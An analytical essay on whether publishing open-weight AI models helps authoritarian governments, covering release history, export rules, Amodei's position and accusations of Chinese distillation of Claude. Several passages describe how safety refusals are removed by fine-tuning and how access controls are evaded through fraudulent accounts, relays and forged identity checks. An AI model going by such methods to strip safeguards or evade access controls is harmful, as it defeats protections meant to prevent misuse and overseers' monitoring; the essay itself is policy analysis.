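# Open-weight AI models, authoritarian states and democracies

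## What open-weight models are and who releases them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta, OpenAI and Amazon in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China have released open-weight models. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's main GPT line, stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs, and users send requests to those servers.

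Much of the political argument about open weights arises because a ministry in Moscow can download the same file as a hospital in Denmark. Some people think publishing weights gives useful tools to governments hostile to the publisher's own. Others reply that those governments would have good AI anyway, and that democracies have more to gain from models that nobody can switch off. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, examined the dispute in the months after the White House's October 2023 order on AI. It concluded that open release may help both allies and adversaries, but that it is unclear how much. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, and different companies now make the best ones.

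### What a download gives its owner

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses them to do arithmetic on an input, such as a question, and produces an answer one fragment at a time. Finding good values for the weights is expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights afterwards costs almost nothing. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3, the download was 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

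Anyone with the model's file can run it on their own hardware, which is called self-hosting. No outside company then sees or limits their requests. The hardware can be an obstacle. Moonshot AI recommended a cluster of 64 or more specialised chips for K3 in *Kimi K3* (2026), though other open-weight models run on a laptop. Anyone with the file can also probe the model for flaws as often as they like, without anyone logging it. Bengio and colleagues add that such probing can reveal weaknesses that similar closed models share.

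Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to adapt it to a purpose. Bengio and colleagues give minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes as examples. Fine-tuning takes far less compute (chips and running time) than the original training, so CSET concluded that American limits on chip sales to China may be less effective if Chinese users can start from a model that somebody else has already trained.

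Fine-tuning is also the usual way to remove safeguards. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. The provider of a closed model also filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts for misuse and can ban customers. These added protections don't constrain someone with a private copy of an open-weight model, who can delete any filtering code that came with it. The trained refusals are harder to remove because they are in the weights, but further training on examples of compliance can undo them.

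Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this worked ten times better against such attacks than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. OpenAI used some of the newer techniques for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It then fine-tuned copies the way an attacker would, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high-risk capability. These results are more reassuring about amateurs than about governments, which may hold the missing data themselves and will often want things that no safeguard blocks, such as translation or ordinary programming.

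Some providers of closed models sell a form of fine-tuning, but it happens on their servers and under their terms. The customer cannot move the fine-tuned model elsewhere and loses access to it if the provider closes the account.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish weights, can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. Deletion doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere, and a motivated government will have saved one. Faults are hard to fix for the same reason. The publisher of an open model can only release a new version and hope that people switch, while the provider of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once.

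Licences do little to change this. Under the terms that Willison quotes for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if its combined revenue with its affiliates exceeds $20 million over twelve months. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) lists other conditions, including branding requirements and bans on certain uses, and notes that courts have not tested many of them. A business with lawyers will probably comply, but an intelligence service that answers to no foreign court has little reason to.

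A publisher that releases a model's weights permanently gives up control of that model only. The released model does not improve on its own, so whoever has a copy falls behind the frontier, the most capable models in existence, unless somebody publishes a better one or they can build on what they have. A single release therefore matters less than a steady supply of new ones.

### Open weights and open source

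Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Lambert calls an AI model open source only if its developer publishes the training data and training code along with the weights, as the American non-profit Ai2 does with OLMo. Few leading developers do this. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, an advocate for openness, covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Chinese state media make the same distinction. Gu Yekai's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), in People's Daily Online, explains that "open source" primarily means open weights when applied to AI models.

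With the weights alone, a foreign government can use a model and adapt it. To build a comparable model from scratch, it would need nearly all the other components too, as CSET notes. In practice, the line between using a model and being able to build one is blurry, because developers often publish part of their method. Moonshot released K3's weights with a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Rival laboratories can learn from those even if they never run K3.

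### Authoritarian states differ in what they lack

An authoritarian state is one whose rulers do not face free elections, independent courts or a free press. The term describes how a government holds power, and the states it covers differ widely in what they can do with computers.

China has large technology companies, many researchers and plenty of money, but it is short of advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful chips and of the equipment for making them. Russia has good programmers and some language models of its own, but sanctions have cut it off from the legal trade in advanced chips, and many of its engineers have emigrated. Iran also has skilled people, but it has less money and has been under sanctions for longer. A small, poor dictatorship such as Eritrea has almost none of the resources needed to train a large model. The United Arab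 Emirates, a rich monarchy that is friendly to Washington, has a state-backed institute that publishes its own open models. A release that adds nothing to China's abilities might still be the best model Eritrea's security service could get, if it had the machines and staff to use it.

### From Llama to Kimi

Developers published model weights before the current dispute began. OpenAI released its first language model openly in 2018. It then withheld the full version of GPT-2 for a time, partly out of concern about influence campaigns, and kept the weights of GPT-3 private (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Much of the industry followed OpenAI in keeping weights private.

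Meta's Llama reversed the trend toward keeping weights private, at first unintentionally. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers and officials who applied for them. On 3 March somebody leaked them to the public. Meta tried within days to have the copies taken down and failed, which clearly showed that even a large company acting quickly cannot pull weights back. On 18 July it released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

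Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024, with a largest version of 405 billion parameters. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt et al., 2025) describes how many Chinese developers, caught unprepared by ChatGPT in late 2022, had first built on Meta's Llama models and their architecture. They soon no longer needed to. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, published R1, a model trained to reason step by step, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in the history of the American stock market. OpenAI responded in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

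American companies did not regain the lead. In April 2026 Meta released a new proprietary model, Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break with the Llama line. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Until then, Chinese companies had usually done both on the same day, according to *哎呀，一般一般，全球第三* (2026), an article in the Guangdong news magazine 南风窗. For those eleven days K3 was in effect a closed model, and Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. It had a commercial reason to release them. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days, and publishing the weights let other firms help meet it.

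In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far such releases were behind the closed frontier. For each one, Raschka measured the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index of test results and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Weights public | Model | Developer | Days behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
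| March 2023 (leak) | Llama | Meta, US | no figure |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 71 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | no figure |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 95 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 64 |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon, US | 175 |

The delay has not shrunk steadily. Meta's best model of 2024 was closer to the frontier at release than R1 or K3 was. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, within Raschka's range of roughly two to six months. Both figures compare publicly available models, and the closed laboratories may have had stronger ones in private for some time.

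The shift to Chinese developers is much clearer. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models lists two from Meta and two from Mistral for 2023, then two from Meta and two from DeepSeek for 2024. Of the ten it lists between January 2025 and August 2026, nine are Chinese and the other is gpt-oss. The list is one researcher's selection, but Raschka's scores also show a Chinese lead, with the best Chinese open model about three months ahead of the best American one in early December 2026.

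That lead may not last. In August 2026, weeks after much of the American industry had signed a letter against restricting open weights, Meta published a family of small open models and said it would open a version of Muse Spark as well. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented this as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December, it published mixed results. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo 77.9 to 74.2 on DeepSWE, a programming test. Ergo won 65.4 to 58.6 on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, though Amazon chose those tasks and ran the test.

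### Two directions of release

While Meta led in open-weight models, the dispute was mostly about what authoritarian states gain when companies in democracies publish weights. Chinese developers' early use of Llama shows that the gain can be real. Its size depends on what each government could otherwise have built, bought or stolen by the same date, so it may differ between China and Iran.

Since 2025, open-weight models have mainly moved from China to democracies, and the same reasoning does not apply. The Chinese government hardly needs a public download to obtain a model made in Beijing, and Russia and Iran can download Kimi K3.1 Pro whatever the US government decides about Ergo. Companies and public bodies in democracies can now run a near-frontier model on their own machines, often free of charge, but the model was trained by a company under a rival state's authority. It is uncertain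 whether this makes the democracies stronger or weaker.

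## The argument that open release helps hostile governments

People who oppose publishing model weights on national-security grounds often argue that hostile governments will download the models and use them against democracies. This argument has four premises, some of which have much better support than others.

1. Access: publishing a model's weights puts the model in every government's hands.
2. No substitute: without the release, a hostile government would lack an equally useful model for long enough to matter.
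3. Conversion: that government can turn the model into working military, police, propaganda or defensive capability.
4. Net loss: what democracies gain from the same release does not make up for this.

All four have to hold for the same government and the same model, so the argument could be right about Iran but wrong about China.

### Evidence that would refute each premise

Hostile governments can almost certainly get any model that is openly released. Meta's failure to contain the Llama leak suggests how hard it would be to keep a published model from a government that wanted it. Whether that government can run the model depends on the hardware the model needs. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the largest Llama 2 model needed two chips, which anyone could rent for about $4 an hour. Kimi K3 needs a large cluster, so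 a poor state under sanctions may have the model but not the hardware to run it, though it can probably run a smaller one.

A substitute is another model, however obtained, that is good enough for the same task. The relevant measure is the marginal gain, which is what the release adds to the capability the government would have had by that date anyway. Seger and colleagues take a similar idea from the researchers Shevlane and Dafoe, who use "counterfactual possession" to mean how likely somebody was to acquire the knowledge without publication. Evidence that a government was already using a comparable model, or could soon have built, bought, copied or stolen one, would refute the premise for that government. How soon it would have to be depends on the use. A four-month wait would hardly matter to a police force building a camera network over three years, but it might matter a lot to a spy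 agency searching for software flaws before somebody patches them.

The conversion premise would fail if a government had a model for a year or two and its weapons, police or propaganda worked no better than with older tools, or if its projects kept stalling for lack of chips, data or trained staff. Shevlane and Dafoe call the ability to make use of a release "absorption and application capacity". A paper by military engineers shows that they are interested in a model, and a tender shows that an agency wants to buy something, but neither shows that the technology works. The most convincing evidence would be a system in service that performs measurably better with the released model than with the alternatives, but armies and secret police seldom publish such comparisons.

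Evidence that democracies gain more than the hostile government does would refute the net-loss premise. This premise is the hardest of the four to test, because no common unit measures both a Danish hospital's savings and a Russian drone's accuracy. People also tend to apply the counterfactual test to only one side. For a Danish company that can already buy access to a better closed model, an open one offers privacy, a lower price and a supply that nobody can cut off, but little new ability.

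Even if all four premises hold, they justify a ban on publishing only if the ban would keep comparable models away from the government in question. An American ban on American releases would not make Kimi K3 unavailable.

### Access, capability and relative advantage

Two governments that download the same model file have equal access to it. Showing that they are equally capable requires separate evidence, and so does showing that the release has helped the hostile government at the other's expense.

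Equal access to a model doesn't give governments equal capability, partly because they have different chips, data and staff. Another reason, according to Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Open-Access AI* (2024), is that Meta withheld Llama's training data. The paper argues that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3. That seems too confident. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says leading laboratories had already trained models of similar ability using Llama 2's architecture and training process. A country with good laboratories can therefore get more from a release than one without them.

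Open release gives democracies and authoritarian states access to the same model, but its effect on their relative advantage, meaning one side's capability compared with the other's, depends on which side was ahead. Suppose that a single score could describe the best model available to each state, and that a democracy has a model that scores 100 while an authoritarian state has one that scores 60. If somebody publishes a model that scores 100 and both states download it, the democracy loses its 40-point lead. If the democracy had started with the 60 and the authoritarian state with the 100, the same download would have removed the democracy's 40-point deficit.

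After any release, each state has whichever model is better, its own or the released one. If the democracy's own model scores D, the authoritarian state's own model scores A, and the released model scores R, the democracy's lead changes from D − A to max(D, R) − max(A, R).

| Democracy's own model | Authoritarian state's own model | Released model | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
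| 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 | −40 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

On this measure, a release can narrow a gap or leave it unchanged, but it can never widen or reverse one. A release therefore cannot improve democracies' position if they lead or worsen it if they trail.

The measure leaves out how well each state uses its models, which can change the answer. Suppose that a state's power is its model's score multiplied by a factor for how well it uses models, and that this factor is 3 for the democracy and 1 for the authoritarian state. If both start with a model that scores 60, their power is 180 and 60. If both then download a model that scores 100, their power is 300 and 100. The gap grows from 120 to 200, although the ratio is still three to one. If the authoritarian state used models better, the gap would grow in its favor instead.

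Both of the original cases now exist at once. American companies have the strongest closed models, so if one of them published its best weights, the democracies' lead would shrink. Chinese companies have the strongest open models, and each new one helps democracies catch up a little if they have no leading laboratory of their own and don't want to depend on American ones. A Chinese release adds little for the United States on this measure, because American companies already have better closed models, but it may still reduce the American lead over Iran or Russia.

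### From misuse to rivalry between states

Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about people who might use a model to make biological weapons or attack power grids. They discussed governments mostly in connection with surveillance, and thought authoritarian ones might be the most likely to use AI to monitor and control their populations. They concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish, at least initially, and suggested alternatives such as releasing a model in stages or giving vetted researchers access. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) similarly proposed that developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable.

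Seger and colleagues deliberately wrote of "highly capable" rather than "frontier" models, because a model can be some way behind the best and still help somebody do great harm. This separates the argument about misuse from the argument about rivalry, which depends mostly on how a model compares with those of other states. A model that every major government has already surpassed may still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist group without affecting the competition between the United States and China.

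In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA published the report on open weights that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for. The report described how developers in "countries of concern" could start from an American model, spend the money they saved on other things, and learn from the model's design. Like CSET, NTIA thought this could weaken American controls on chip sales. It listed possible military uses, including target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms.

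NTIA was much less sure how far any of this was happening. It called the added risk to military and intelligence research unknown and said it would vary by country. OpenAI had said in its comments that it could disrupt state-linked hackers using ChatGPT because it controlled access to the model. NTIA observed that hostile states might therefore use closed models even when open ones are available, which counts against the premise that they have no substitute for open models.

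But NTIA also thought American open models could spread American technology and norms, strengthen ties with allies such as South Korea, Taiwan, France and Poland, and give developing countries less reason to use models from countries of concern. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government watch for new risks and measure how long open models take to match closed ones.

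Much of this reasoning depended on American developers being ahead. NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made elsewhere. Chinese developers had less to gain from American releases once DeepSeek and Moonshot moved ahead.

### The rule that exempted open weights

In January 2025, six months after the NTIA report, the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open ones. The requirement was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also extended the limits on chip exports. The bureau, which runs American export controls, gave military and intelligence applications, weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and mass surveillance as its reasons.

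The threshold was 10^26 training operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. So were closed models less powerful than the best open one, even above the threshold. This second exemption put the no-substitute premise into law, since it makes little sense to restrict a model when a better one is free. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The National Law Review joked about how hard it would be for companies to compare their closed models with published ones to see whether they needed a licence.

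Under the exemption, an American company would have needed a licence to send its most advanced weights to one customer in Beijing, but not to publish them to the whole world. The bureau explained that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes this explanation and argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. This is too harsh if the aim was to stop the theft or quiet sale of models that companies wanted to keep private. But the rule did nothing to limit what hostile governments could download, and the White House said in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule would not inhibit open publication "in any way".

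The controls on weights never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration began rescinding the rule on 13 May. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau promised a replacement but gave no date.

The government's next restriction on access to models also applied to closed ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The letter cited possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report described in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic responded by removing access for everyone,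 according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, and the department later authorised release to specific trusted partners.

One letter was enough to withdraw a closed model worldwide. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 about six weeks later, and no letter could withdraw those worldwide. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

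### Amodei's two concerns

K3 started a dispute among American AI companies over restrictions on open models. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 27 July, the day K3's weights were released, Amodei explained Anthropic's position in a post on the company's website.

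Amodei's main concern is that authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, will build models more powerful than American ones. Those governments might then achieve permanent military superiority or repress their own people far more severely than they can now. Amodei says that whether these models are released with open weights is "irrelevant" to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to China's People's Liberation Army and Ministry of State Security.

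The secondary concern is that someone might use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model might itself behave in ways its developers did not intend. Openness does matter to Amodei here. He thinks open-weight models, wherever they come from, may be riskier than closed ones because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them.

Amodei proposes three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that without American chips China cannot build more powerful models than the United States does, a claim that depends on how well such controls work.
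- Governments should act against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Amodei thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but cannot take it past.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release. To be effective the tests would have to be global, so China would have to agree to them.

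The post rejects a ban on open-weight models, and Amodei calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He also disputes the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

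Little of this is the four-premise argument. Amodei fears what authoritarian states build for themselves, and that fear would be just as strong if nobody ever published weights again. The post applies the word "irrelevant" only to models that authoritarian states build, and does not discuss what would happen if an American company published its best weights. Amodei's view of distillation suggests an answer. If copying a model's outputs can bring China within months of the frontier, having the model itself should bring it closer still. That would support the no-substitute premise for the few most capable models, but it has little bearing on ordinary open releases.

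### Who profits from the argument

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free alternatives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports a broader charge, which Sacks also makes, that rules meant to improve safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

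Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He conceded in the post that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". His denial that Anthropic advocated a ban is a good answer to the specific accusation, and anyone can check it against the company's public statements, but his claim about his own goal can't be checked.

Amodei's three measures would probably help Anthropic too. Chinese competitors would have fewer chips and could no longer train on Claude's answers. Developers of open models might find safety tests harder to pass, since they can't rely on monitoring users after release. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict models built independently. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was behind the industry letter, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open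 models and would lose business under the chip controls Amodei wants. These commercial interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't show whether a government had a substitute for an open model or could use one.

The White House didn't adopt Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber capabilities of leading models before release, and reportedly left open-weight models out. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests it did so because users can strip the safeguards from an open model after any review, and because the administration wanted American companies to publish more open models.

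By November the argument in Washington was mostly about Americans using Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report comparing the spread of these models to that of Huawei's network equipment. The administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped disclosure would discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing.

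## What authoritarian governments can obtain without an open release

A government that doesn't get a particular open release may still get something just as good. It can train its own model, download one that another country's developers have published, copy the abilities of a closed model, rent access to one through a middleman, or steal its weights. China can do all of these, while Eritrea can probably do little more than download or rent a model.

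### Training a model at home

China is the only authoritarian state whose companies train models close to the frontier. Their main handicap is a shortage of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the well-known Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

In its November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security said that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute were keeping them going. The Chinese government can therefore count on having good domestic models even if none of these companies makes a profit, at least while the subsidies last.

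Training their own models is slow and expensive for other authoritarian states. A country starting from nothing has to build a data centre and assemble a research team first, and its model would probably be worse than one it could have downloaded on the first day.

### Downloading somebody else's model

Any government can use another country's open model as soon as the developer publishes it, and the only large cost is the hardware. An American open model released in December 2026 would therefore give Iran's government little that it couldn't already download, unless the model was better than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro in at least some speciality.

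Iran and Russia could lose access to new Chinese models. The House committee mentions reports that China has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. China might exempt them, but if it didn't, a strong American open release would be much more useful to both governments than it is now.

### Copying a closed model by distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. The answers are most useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. Developers also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts, and they use those grades to guide further training.

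Distillation takes much less compute than training a model from scratch, as Amodei noted in the July post for Anthropic, but it still requires advanced chips and a team that can already train large models. China can therefore use it far more effectively than other authoritarian states.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Chinese companies are accused of doing this to American models without permission. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, as TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically and had used outside routing services to get round OpenAI's access restrictions.

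Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In June, in a letter to two senators that Reuters saw, the company accused Alibaba of a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much higher figures.

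| Date of accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | no dates given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | no dates given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | no dates given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
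| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. DeepSeek's July figure averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, several times the entire total alleged against it in February. Some of that rise may be because Anthropic got better at detecting the traffic. The September report also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of using a shell company to set up its own reseller of American models.

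Anthropic has given some reasons for its attributions. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of that traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the logs, but the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September. They named six companies and said political leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice without directing it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

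The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and shown them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training, but it also got a better product to sell. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help build the software it trains models with. That isn't distillation, though it may have been just as useful.

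### What the accused have said

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters when the June letter came out, and had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the next day. The newspaper's article, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), quoted Tian Feng, former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The Chinese embassy had already called similar claims in an April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

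Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Kimi K3 had come out only about two weeks after Fable 5, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Xian and outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

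Xian's reply is a strong argument against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, since a model of K3's size surely takes longer than two weeks to train, but a weaker one against the idea that distillation helped. A developer can add a teacher model's answers in the last weeks of training, and Fable had been available for a few days in June before the Commerce Department's order. Moonshot could also have used older models. The federal advisory lists 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled for K2 and K3, including Fable 5, and Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's activity is mostly about Claude Opus.

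The experts in Shen's article also argued that copying a model's outputs can't be theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in them. They may be right about the law, but the premise that China has no substitute for an open release depends on whether China can get the capability another way, legally or not.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Anthropic wrote in February that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The three American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on extraction.

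Some researchers who study open models disagree. Lambert's February article for Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. Lambert thought Moonshot and MiniMax had made much broader use of Claude. Anthropic's later count for DeepSeek is about eighty times higher, so Lambert's judgement of DeepSeek no longer fits the accusation. More generally, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that answers from a frontier model are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but holds that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

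Another objection, made in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* by a writer who had visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, is that people in Washington were treating the conduct of a few companies as that of the whole country. This was a fair point about the February accusations, which named three laboratories. By September, Anthropic and the federal agencies had between them named eight companies, including most of the developers whose open models people outside China use.

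The best evidence would come from cutting a laboratory off from closed models and seeing whether its next model suffered. The closest thing so far is Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic reports that its safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's, which they considered less well protected. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers in place of Claude or GPT. Chinese developers would therefore still have teachers that are a few months old if they were completely cut off from closed models.

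Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because it supports chip controls, and Chinese progress is weaker evidence that the existing controls have failed if it comes from copying. But how much of that progress comes from distillation matters less for open weights than for chip policy. The Chinese government has a good model without an American open release, whether China got there mostly by distilling closed models or mostly by its own work. The two views differ mainly on whether stopping distillation would put China further behind.

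### Renting a closed model through middlemen

Laboratories distil Claude through a grey market that also serves ordinary customers in China. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes how this market works, drawing on research by Zilan Qian. Sellers register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and accept local payment. If the provider requires proof of identity, the sellers forge it or recruit someone in a poor country to pass the check in person. Relays known as "transfer stations" forward customers' requests so that they seem to come from elsewhere.

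Gray-market sellers charge 70 to 90% less than the official prices. They keep prices low by using free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several people and selling customers' conversations to model developers as training data. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also describes this trade in conversations. Some sellers cheat by charging for a frontier model and delivering a cheaper one.

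This route is cheap and almost immediate, and it gives a government access to the frontier model itself instead of an imitation. It doesn't require chips or researchers, so even a poor state could use it. It also extends beyond China. Anthropic found that a group it links to Russian state espionage had used Claude throughout its operations, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia.

The drawback of using American models through middlemen is that an American company can read the requests. One of the Moonshot customers whose requests went to Claude was analysing surveillance footage of one person, and Anthropic thinks this customer was probably affiliated with the PLA, China's armed forces. DeepSeek passed on requests that included working passwords for a government database, from somebody working with the data of a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry. These users apparently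 did not know that Anthropic could see what they were doing. An intelligence service that reads Anthropic's report will probably keep its secrets away from hosted models, including Chinese ones. It can run an open model on its own machines instead, even if that model is somewhat worse. So access through middlemen is a good substitute for an open model in routine work, but not in secret work.

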